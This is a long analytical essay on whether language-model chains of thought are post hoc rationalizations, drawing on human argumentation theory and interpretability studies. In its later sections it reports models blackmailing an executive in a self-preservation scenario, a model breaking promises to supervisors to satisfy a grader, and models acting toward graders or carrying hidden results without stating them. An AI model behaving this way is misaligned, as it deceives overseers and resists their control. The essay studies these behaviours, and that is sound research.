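In a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's article, the psychologist Jonathan Evans accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people then also used it to imagine situations that have never occurred and act on what they expect. His examples are politicians who have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945 and scientists who forecast the climate. Recent evidence suggests that even in Wason's puzzle, people may hold back an intuitive answer when they can't find a justification for it.

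Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning alone can work. They say that reasoning probably leads to good decisions in most cases, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify, and that its greatest achievements, such as science, come from people arguing over generations. Climate forecasting is a better example for their side than for Evans's. Their concession about reasoning alone matters for any comparison with AI, because it means reasoning can do things it didn't evolve for, just as feet that evolved for walking can also run. Knowing what reasoning evolved for therefore doesn't tell us what a particular piece of reasoning is doing.

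Jean-Louis Dessalles, another commentator, doubts the evolutionary story. Natural selection doesn't favor a trait because it improves a group's shared knowledge, so he asks what the speaker gains. He suggests that people argue to show off their ability to detect lies and errors. Mercier replies that each side gains as an individual, as Martin and Sarah do. This answers the objection about groups but doesn't rule out showing off, which would also make people good at attacking each other's arguments. Mercier and Sperber admit that there is hardly any archaeological evidence to settle the matter. The dispute matters little for AI models, which have no ancestors who argued. They could only have picked up the same habits from human text or from similar pressures in training.

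Christopher Wolfe's objection is more awkward for the theory, because it concerns how people argue now. He and a colleague assigned people a side to defend in an essay, after giving them sources on both sides to read. People ignored the other side just as often when they disagreed with the position they were defending as when they agreed with it. Wolfe also found that essays are more persuasive when they raise and rebut objections than when they leave them out. If reasoning evolved to persuade, it is odd that its most famous bias makes people less persuasive. The likely reply is that an essay has no opponent, whereas in conversation the other person supplies the objections, and preparing for all of them in advance would waste effort.

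Wolfe also questions how strict listeners are. In one of his studies, people agreed more that Paul should walk to the store when the claim came with the reason that exercise can lead to immortality than when it came with no reason.

Another difficulty is that the theory can explain bias in almost any setting. Mercier and Sperber predict that true confirmation bias occurs only when people argue, but they treat much biased reasoning in private as preparation for a possible argument. This account is testable because it predicts that people will rely more on defensible reasons when they expect to defend a choice. Mercier and Sperber cite experiments in which people did so when their decisions were going to be public.

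### Models defending an answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor their own answers. They asked a model questions such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After it answered, they sent it a second message with another model's supposed answer and accuracy, then let it choose again. Sometimes the message gave no advice. They either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

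Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1 percent of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when it was hidden. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, the effect vanished, and it changed the answer in 33.2 percent of cases with the answer visible and 31.3 percent with it hidden. So Gemma favored an answer that the conversation presented as its own, rather than whatever answer was in the text. It still usually corrected an obviously wrong answer that the researchers had planted for a very easy question. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also changed their answers less often when their first answers were visible.

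This resembles the leniency that people show toward their own arguments, but Gemma's response to disagreement does not resemble their strictness toward other people's. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, that is about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. In this example, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would lower the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would switch answers. Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50 percent, which makes the advice worthless, Gemma usually abandoned a hidden answer if its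 confidence in that answer had been below about 0.77.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They also conclude that the models had no confirmation bias in this experiment, because they did not give extra weight to supporting advice. But the argumentative theory describes a bias in which arguments people look for, and Gemma neither read nor wrote any arguments. It saw only an answer and a number for how far to trust it. The experiment therefore shows more about how the model decides how much to trust advice than about how it reasons.

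A more direct test of the theory could use the chain of thought in which a model refuses to help the daughter get into her late father's email account. In a new conversation, the experimenter would show the same model that text, describe it as either the model's own earlier reasoning or another model's, and ask for a list of its weaknesses. The theory predicts more and better criticisms when the model thinks another model wrote the text. The experimenter should also repeat the test with reasoning that another model actually wrote, because the model may criticize text in its own style less, whatever the label.

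### Models arguing in groups

In the master's dissertation *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) asks whether the argumentative theory holds for groups of models. In the main experiment, four models, ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. In each of four rounds, the models then criticized one another's answers and revised their own.

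The group's scores rose and moved closer together. They stayed almost the same when each model revised its answers alone. When irrelevant remarks replaced the criticism, the larger models' scores hardly changed and the smaller models' scores fell. Groups of four copies of one model did not improve either, whether the model had 8, 27 or 675 billion parameters. These results fit a theory in which arguments help when they are real and come from someone with a different view.

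It also fits a simpler explanation. The weaker models may have copied the largest one's answers without being persuaded, and a group of four identical models has no better model to copy. Mercier and Sperber could answer the same objection about Wason's puzzle with transcripts and with groups in which nobody had known the solution. Pecher didn't run a version in which the models exchanged answers without criticism, which would have helped test this. But a model with 30 billion parameters overtook the one with 675 billion, which counts against simple copying.

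The critics' strictness is not evidence for the theory, because Pecher had instructed them to point out errors. They also didn't always judge well. On the question "Are you a human?", one model occasionally persuaded the whole group that another was a version of itself, although the record of the debate showed otherwise. When all four models were very small, the group tended to get worse even though the models differed, because disagreement can't help much if none of them recognizes a good argument.

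Pecher also looked for the difference between producing and judging arguments by checking ten of the questions by hand. The models gave 16 more correct answers out of 200 in the debate than when revising alone (the figure in the text is 18, but the table adds up to 16). Two of those came before any criticism, and the largest model did worse in the debate. This is too little evidence to support a conclusion. The questions were also factual, and Mercier's figures suggest that groups gain less when nobody can prove who is right.

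### Who reads a chain of thought?

The theory's predictions depend on the reasoner having someone to persuade. The user is the obvious audience for a model's final answer, but its chain of thought may have no audience, or several.

If nobody reads the chain of thought, the argumentative theory gives no reason to expect a one-sided case for refusing the daughter, or any case at all. A model might still write one out of habit, having learned from text that people mostly wrote for readers. If so, its reasoning should be about equally one-sided whether the prompt says the reasoning is private or says an auditor will check it. A person who expected an audit would probably take more care to make the decision defensible.

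In a sense, a chain of thought always has one reader, because the model reads its earlier reasoning tokens when it produces the next one. But the writer and the reader are the same network, and argument is useful mainly where people have different interests or don't fully trust each other. If the model's later computation is the only audience, the chain of thought should look like working notes, with intermediate results, considerations on both sides and little effort to persuade. The danger would be that the model checks those notes too leniently. If Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answers extends to its own reasoning, a model may build on an early mistake that it would have caught in someone else's text.

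During training, the audience that matters may be a grader. For a model, the nearest equivalent of an evolved function is whatever raised its score. If the grader reads the chain of thought, training will favor reasons the grader accepts, whether or not they produced the verdict. We should then expect one-sided reasoning that is just good enough to pass. This would resemble justifying oneself more than debating, because a grader doesn't argue back. If the grader scores only the final answer, training doesn't directly favor such reasoning.

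Some products show users the chain of thought or a summary of it. If the model is writing for the user, the theory predicts that it will argue for its verdict and leave her to raise objections in her next message. The theory also predicts, as Trouche and colleagues note, that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and superficially when they agree. The daughter will look hard for flaws in the reasons for refusing her. A burglar who has talked a model into helping him has no motive to check why it agreed, so users are unlikely to catch the most important errors, those that lead a model to help with something harmful.

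The paragraph about the email account looks more like notes than a lawyer's brief, since an advocate for refusal would be unlikely to mention the daughter's grief except to rebut it. But Ri and colleagues found that most such turns in a chain of thought don't change the outcome, so the balance may be superficial. One could compare many chains of thought with the explanations the same models give users. If the explanations regularly omit opposing considerations that appear in the chains of thought, the models are writing differently for the two audiences. If both are equally one-sided, the chain of thought may already be written with a reader in mind.

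Boppana and colleagues argue that reasoning models are not cooperative speakers. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners normally assume a speaker is cooperative, meaning that the speaker tells them what is true and relevant, and as much as they need to know. When a person says "let me reconsider", we infer that she is undecided. That inference can fail with a model, which may keep writing such phrases long after a probe can read its answer. The argumentative theory allows for uncooperative speakers, since they are the reason people need epistemic vigilance. But even a liar is talking to someone and wants to be believed. If a chain of thought isn't written for any human reader, reading it is more like overhearing a stranger mutter, and we shouldn't assume it is meant either to inform or to deceive us.

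We can still judge the argument without trusting the model. Mercier and Sperber point out that a competent audience finds a mathematical proof just as convincing when it comes from a scoundrel. In the same way, a reader can decide whether doubts about the daughter's identity are a good reason to send her to the email provider. But the chain of thought is only testimony that those doubts made the model refuse, and we need some independent reason to believe it.

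## How reasoning tokens shape the answer that follows

One such reason might come from the way a model works. A person can reach a verdict, announce it and only then start looking for reasons. A reasoning model writes its reasons first, and everything it has written becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. This suggests an argument that theories of human rationalization can't apply to it:

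1. A rationalization makes no difference to the verdict it defends.
2. Reasoning tokens are among the causes of the answer.
3. Therefore, a chain of thought is not a rationalization.

For some problems, a model's architecture makes written reasoning necessary, as the second premise suggests. But both premises have exceptions, and many moral verdicts seem to be among them.

### What fits into one forward pass

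During a forward pass, each layer updates a token's activations, starting with attention. The layer compares the token's activations with those of each earlier token, gives each earlier token a weight, and adds in information from them in proportion to the weights. It then processes the result and passes it to the next layer. When the model in the email example is about to write "So I shouldn't", it can read back its earlier sentence "I can't check that she is who she says she is" by drawing on the activations at that sentence, along with those at the daughter's request.

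Information moves only up through the layers and forward along the text, so lower layers can't use what a higher layer computed at an earlier token unless the model writes it down. Each token the model writes adds another pass and enters it at the bottom layer, so every layer can process it. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel, but it hardly changes how many steps the network can do in sequence in a single pass.

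Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do between one readable token and the next. They break the network's work into simple operations with at most two inputs, then count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two, then one. For Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, the depth is at most

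$$11322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text so far. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. Writing 1,000 reasoning tokens, on the other hand, lets the model string together 1,000 passes, which comes to more than 11 million steps. These are steps of arithmetic, and a single inference of the kind a person would notice might take a great many of them. The formula also gives only an upper bound, and it depends on counting written tokens as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit is a judgment call.

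A puzzle in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit. An object can sit in 60 orientations, and the model has to say which one it ends up in after a series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so the model can't just count how often each one occurs. In an abstract version of the puzzle, small models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even after 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing. Models that had learned to answer without a chain of thought could track about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

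He and colleagues also prove that replacing a chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on its content limits accuracy to the best that a fixed number of passes can achieve on the task, however the model was trained. They call this limit the task's ceiling. The theorem applies as inputs grow longer, so it doesn't show that any particular short question needs a chain of thought. In practice, models may need one much sooner than their depth suggests. Qwen3-32B has far more than eight layers, yet it solved 62 percent of puzzles with four rotations when it could reason and at most 3 percent when it couldn't.

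### A refusal and a train crash

The prompt already contains everything relevant to the daughter's request, including her grief and the lack of proof of who she is. A network can process these facts in parallel and weigh them in one pass. He and colleagues list guardrails, the systems that screen requests for harm, among the tasks that a single pass should be able to handle. If that is right, the model doesn't need its chain of thought to decide the daughter's case, though the chain may still influence the decision.

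Suppose a train crash has injured 40 people and a model has to assign them to hospitals. It starts with the most seriously injured and sends each person to the nearest hospital that still has the right kind of bed. Each assignment depends on the ones before it, so where the last person goes, and whether she gets a bed at all, depends on the other 39. A model that writes "Person 12 to St. Mary's, no burn beds left there" can start from that sentence when it gets to person 13. If it wrote nothing, it would have to work through the whole sequence in one pass. As in the rotation puzzle, every step changes the starting point for the next, though the theorem doesn't cover this problem.

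If a model can't compute a verdict about the last person without reasoning, it can't have reached that verdict before reasoning. The order claim, that the verdict comes before the reasoning, is therefore false for a large enough disaster. But the model may have settled on the principle of treating the most seriously injured first as soon as it had processed the prompt, and may use the chain of thought only to work out who goes where. Haidt's theory is about judgments like the choice of that principle, so it allows for reasoning to work out the assignments.

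Some triage problems don't need a written record. If one hospital has ten beds, the model can decide whether a person gets one by checking whether fewer than ten people have worse injuries, and a network can make all those comparisons at once.

### Rationalizations that help cause a verdict

The premise that a rationalization makes no difference is true by definition of post hoc reasoning, which comes after the verdict and so can't have produced it. But people also rationalize before they decide. The man who finds a wallet wants to keep it from the start, but if Kunda is right, he won't keep it unless he can think of a justification that seems reasonable. In that case, the thought that the owner won't miss the money is an excuse that also helps cause him to keep it.

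In people too, a justification can affect later judgments, as the lasting effects of choice blindness show. But Levy and colleagues point out that people use notes only to supplement their memory, whereas a model has no other record. A justification therefore affects later verdicts more directly in a model. Its influence is also harder to escape, because a person can forget a justification, while in a model it remains part of the input for every later token.

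In a hiring experiment by Macar and colleagues, a model's stated reasons seem to have helped cause its decisions while hiding what lay behind them. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman, and a White man. For eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, they generated 500 chains of thought per name, grouped the sentences by meaning, and resampled to estimate how each kind of sentence affected the decision. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made an interview less likely.

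The model tended to mention different considerations for Black women than for White men. On average, these differences accounted for about 78 percent of the name's effect on the decision. (That figure comes from a statistical analysis of which sentences appeared, without resampling, and the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.)

If the analysis is right, the name affected the decision mostly through the stated reasons. Writing that a candidate was overqualified made the model less likely to offer an interview, but the model might not have written this about someone with a different name. The no-effect claim is therefore false of such a chain of thought, but the misreport claim is at least partly true, because the stated reasons leave out the name's influence. One could save the argument by using "rationalization" only for reasoning that has no effect, but the argument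 would then no longer show whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, which is what most people want to know.

### Causes that don't work through their meaning

A sentence in the reasoning might help cause an answer because of what it says, or merely because producing it lets the network do more computation before answering. The argument from causal role does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

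Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, give a model room for more computation without any written reasoning. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small model to detect whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, using a form of addition that ignores carrying. It did badly on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but it was always right when it could produce dots first. Each dot gives the network another position at which to add up one pair of numbers, and a later layer can check whether any third number brings a pair's sum to zero. The model needed specially designed training examples to learn this, and the commercial models of the time did no better with dots than without them.

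Larger models have since learned, without special training, to use filler tokens for computation. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what you get by adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died. It was right 54 percent of the time when it answered immediately and about 72 percent when 100 or more dots, numbers or letters came before the answer. They then replaced the activations at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The answer to that other question typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave it in 13 percent of cases. With a decoding method that required no training, they could also recover most of the intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, from the activations at the filler tokens, even though these results didn't appear in the text.

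A row of dots helped cause these answers without being a reason for anything. The argument from causal role therefore doesn't show that the sentence about the daughter's grief does more than a dot would. Dots can't replace everything in a chain of thought, though. The next token is a dot whatever the network works out at the current one, so no result gets back to the bottom layer. Dots make the computation wider but not deeper, and a model with 40 people to place could not use them to record which beds are free.

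Tokens can also carry results in a code that readers don't know. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each number depends on the earlier ones. The program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, so it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It needs these notes to continue, but none of them means what it appears to mean. They suggest that when a model writes that it needs to reconsider its approach, the phrase might likewise serve some other purpose.

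Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes 2025 work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter. But as Levy and colleagues note, the models in such experiments had been trained to produce irrelevant text. The results therefore show that a model can work this way, but they don't show that ordinary models do. Levy and colleagues think that pretraining on human writing may incline models to use words in their normal senses.

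On moral questions, the evidence is mixed on whether the meaning of a model's reasoning shapes its answer. *MOREBENCH* replaced models' reasoning with experts' arguments, and the models mostly adopted the experts' side. This suggests that the models responded to the arguments' ordinary meaning, since the experts can't have been writing in a private code. But some small models reached opposite verdicts after opening sentences that meant almost the same thing, and meaning is unlikely to explain that difference.

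Part of the difficulty is that experiments often change several things at once. Switching off a model's reasoning, as Madur did, removes both the reasoning text and the extra computation. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) separates three possible sources of improvement: the meaning of the text, the path that the hidden activations take, and the amount of computation. Wang thinks current evidence supports treating the activations as the main thing to study, except in tasks that force a model to rely on its written steps. Assigning 40 people to hospitals would be such a task, though responding to the daughter's request probably would not.

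### Where the answer stops changing

Even reasoning that could affect the answer may come too late to do so. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut three models' chains of thought after every sentence and forced an answer each time. They recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in its forced answer after sentence $i$, then looked for the sentence with the largest rise:

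$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

They call this sentence the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, confidence typically rose 4.6 times as much there as at the next largest rise, so it usually jumped instead of building up gradually. Gemma 4 26B often reached the boundary after only 13 to 23 percent of its chain of thought, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent. Before the boundary, the models sometimes settled confidently on one answer and later replaced it. After it, they often kept hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer stayed the same.

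Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the answer without affecting it. Their results suggest that this is too strong. They altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning about mathematics competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs when they altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61 percent when they altered a fifth of those before it and cut off the rest of the reasoning. However, altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed the answer in 28 percent of runs. So the later steps can overturn an answer. They usually leave it unchanged because they support it, but they are still useful as a check.

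The study also can't measure how often the model has the answer before reasoning, because the researchers left out problems the model got right without a chain of thought. All the problems came from mathematics, logic and science. Forcing a model to answer may make it commit sooner than it otherwise would.

Forced answers can mislead researchers about which sentences matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found this with hard mathematics problems. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first headed for 20, or four for each of the five digits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose the model then decides to check by converting the number to decimal. If an experimenter forces an answer after every sentence, the multiplications will look most important, since the answer changes when their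 result arrives. But the decision to convert the number made the difference, because once the model has made that decision, it will do those multiplications on almost any run.

Resampling gives the decision its due. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence $S_i$ and kept those in which the model had written a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. They then compared the answers $A'$ in those runs with the answers $A$ in runs that contained the original sentence:

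$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Across 20 chains of thought from one model, the sentences with the most influence were plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as "Wait". Scalena and colleagues observed hedging that had no effect on the answer. Both findings can hold because the same words can affect the answer early in a chain of thought but not later, and Bogdan and colleagues had excluded everything after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations agreed.

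Macar and colleagues applied a stricter version of resampling to the blackmail scenario mentioned earlier, in which company emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and will delete the AI assistant that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and resampled until the meaning of a given sentence no longer appeared anywhere later in the text. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and the model's decision hardly changed without them. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

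A stated motive that has no effect on the decision fits Haidt's theory, but the result has other possible explanations. A plan to email the executive about his affair is almost the decision itself, so it would be strange if removing it made no difference. The prompt also included an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, so self-preservation could have influenced the model whether or not it wrote that motive down. Macar and colleagues accept that resampling can't establish what happens inside the network.

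### Which tokens moral verdicts depend on

A stretch of reasoning can carry out computation that the answer needs, fix one of several possible outcomes, or have no effect on the answer. Two tests, used together, should tell these cases apart.

| What the reasoning does | If dots replace it | If the model writes it again | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries needed computation | The answer is often wrong | The model writes equivalent steps and the answer stays the same | The record of free hospital beds |
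| Locks in an outcome | The model falls back on whatever the prompt favors | The answer often changes | An opening sentence that leads to refusal |
| Does nothing to the answer | No change | No change | Rechecking after the commitment boundary |

Turning reasoning off usually left the models' moral verdicts unchanged, so most of the verdicts tested don't seem to need the extra computation that reasoning tokens provide. Most changes of direction in the reasoning text didn't affect the verdict either, but when different chains of thought led to different verdicts, the text did fix which one the model gave.

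The remark that a candidate is overqualified doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. It makes one outcome somewhat more likely, but later sentences also affect the result. We would expect the same of a consideration in honest deliberation, so we can't tell from this pattern alone whether the remark reflects deliberation or bias.

These findings come mostly from questions that a single pass could plausibly settle, such as whether to answer a request or whether an act is permissible. Few of the experiments use moral problems in which each decision changes the next. Researchers could give a model crashes with 5, 10, 20 and 40 injured people, replace the assignments in its chain of thought with dots, and see how large a crash has to be before its final assignments go wrong. They could also leave the rule out of the prompt and check whether the model adopts the same one with and without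 its chain of thought. If it does, the reasoning is needed to apply the rule but not to choose it.

The size at which the assignments go wrong will probably grow as models improve. He and colleagues found that models could solve between 13 and 33 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems without their chains of thought, and the largest model did best. Brauer and colleagues cite a test in which Gemini 3 Pro, with no written reasoning, correctly answered 18 percent of questions that chain three facts together, and 34 percent when given 300 filler tokens. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the fewer moral questions will require it to write out its real reasoning.

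## What outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards in reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning even when it could reach a verdict without doing so, and its training shaped what it writes. If the score in training depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for making its reasoning persuasive. This may be a second reason that theories of human rationalization don't fit models. Whether it is depends on how scoring the answer changes the reasoning before it, and on what a model has to do to earn that score.

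### How the score reaches the reasoning

In a common form of reinforcement learning, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt and each one gets a reward. The software then calculates how much better or worse each response did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $A_i$ is the group-relative advantage. Training makes the tokens of response $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

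Suppose a model writes four responses to the daughter who wants to get into her late father's email account. A judge gives a reward of 1 to responses that decline and explain the provider's procedure, and 0 to responses that help her get past the security questions.

| Response | Chain of thought | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weighs her grief against her father's privacy, then thinks of the provider | Declines and explains | 1 | +1 |
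| B | Leans toward refusing from the start and collects reasons to refuse | Declines and explains | 1 | +1 |
| C | Weighs the same considerations and decides that heirs may read a parent's papers | Helps | 0 | −1 |
| D | Leans toward helping from the start and collects reasons to help | Helps | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which gives advantages of exactly +1 and −1. Every token in a response shares its advantage. B's excuses therefore get as much credit as A's deliberation, and C loses as much as D, although C may contain the most careful thinking of the four. The sentence "But she is grieving" becomes more likely because of A and less likely because of C, so the two effects roughly cancel. (Some other methods estimate a separate value for each token. They can pick out the sentences that make a high reward more likely, but a good excuse may be one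 of them.)

Training favors deliberation only if it earns more reward on average. Suppose half of a large group of responses deliberate and half merely justify, and that 70 percent of the deliberating responses and 50 percent of the justifying ones earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the deliberating responses an average advantage of about +0.2 and the justifying ones about −0.2. If both kinds earned the reward equally often, both average advantages would be zero, and training would have no systematic effect on which kind the model writes.

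When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero. If the judge scores only the verdict, the model therefore learns nothing about how to reason from a request it always refuses. Since most refusals are predictable, this probably applies to a large share of requests. Rare verdicts have a much larger effect. If only one response in four earns the reward, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the reasoning that preceded the rare success more likely, even if that reasoning contributed nothing to the success.

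Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with an equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a response shows some trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's responses, and $\omega$ is a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose half of the model's responses argue for only one side. If their probability rises by 2 percent on average and that of the others falls by 2 percent, the covariance is 0.01, and the share of one-sided responses rises from 50 to 51 percent. This can happen even if one-sidedness isn't one of the reward's criteria. Soubki and colleagues compare it to the breeding experiments of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist whose foxes, bred only for tameness, also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

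### When a program can check the answer

A program can assign the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer. Reasoning that makes the right answer more likely also makes the reward more likely, while a fluent defense of a wrong guess earns nothing. This should make reasoning good for finding answers, which is the opposite of the purpose claim about people. For a few moral problems, a program can check part of the answer. If a model has to send 40 injured people to hospitals, a program can check whether it has used more beds than exist, but not whether it put the right people first.

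A chain of thought can help in this way without making much sense to a reader. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and the model tended to mix languages in its reasoning. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. In the same article, Kambhampati argues that checkable answers let a model succeed by imitating what the steps of a solution usually look like, without learning a general method.

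Rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to rely on something other than its own reasoning. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a remark such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 25 percent of the time or less, it learned to ignore them.

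Deferring to suggestions earned reward, although Soubki and colleagues treat it as a side effect because the reward didn't target it. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the score. The model had found a strategy that worked better than its own poor arithmetic. It answered with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show what a chain of thought would have looked like. If the model had also had to show its working, it would probably have produced some calculations contrived to reach the suggested answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backward from a hint to get the value of a cosine.

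### When a judge sees only the answer

Most moral verdicts have no answer key, so a person or another model has to score them. If the judge reads only the final answer, a chain of thought earns reward by helping the model produce an answer the judge will score highly. For example, it might state the rules the judge applies or identify a likely objection to the explanation given with the verdict.

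This is closer to the purpose claim, since there is now a judge to satisfy. But the reasoning could still help choose the verdict, much as people in Mercier and Sperber's example chose a cockroach-shaped chocolate over a smaller heart-shaped one because the choice was easier to defend. The chain of thought also doesn't have to persuade anyone, so we should expect polished explanations in the answers and, in some chains of thought, fairly frank calculations about what will please the judge.

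*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports such calculations in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards guide its behavior. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

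The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognized a test. They described both preferences because a model that wants to please users, if told only the grader's preference, might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

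In one test, the model has to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. A version of o3 from late in the training run broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version also sided with the grader more often on neutral questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, while its choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

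This is good evidence that sensitivity to the grader increased, but the late version may also have learned more from documents about graders than the early one did, which would widen the gap even if the model's aims had not changed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not find it. OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning on o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

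The late version's choice to break or keep its promise depended heavily on which one it thought would score well, and its chain of thought often stated this explicitly. When it did, the chain of thought was an honest report of a bad reason rather than a rationalization. The misreport claim is false in those cases, and so is the part of the purpose claim about reasoning not helping to find the verdict. Only the idea that reasoning serves to win someone's approval remains.

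Models don't always write down their reasoning about the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts but reasoned about the grader in only 30 to 32 percent. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

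Højmark and colleagues expect further training to increase reward-seeking, because guessing what the grader wants works on many different tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. For example, if developers replace 1,000 rounds on one task with ten rounds on each of 100 tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets ten rounds of practice, while a habit of guessing what the grader wants can still get 1,000.

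Varied training on coding and mathematics could therefore affect how a model reasons about promises, even if no developer ever scored its moral reasoning. The resulting habit would resemble a concern for reputation more than a lawyer's defense of a fixed position. In Haidt's account, people also shift their opinions toward those of a partner they are about to meet.

### When developers teach or grade the reasoning

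Developers can also shape the chain of thought directly. An influential early method is OpenAI's deliberative alignment (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), which is meant to make models consult a written safety policy in their reasoning before deciding whether to comply with a request.

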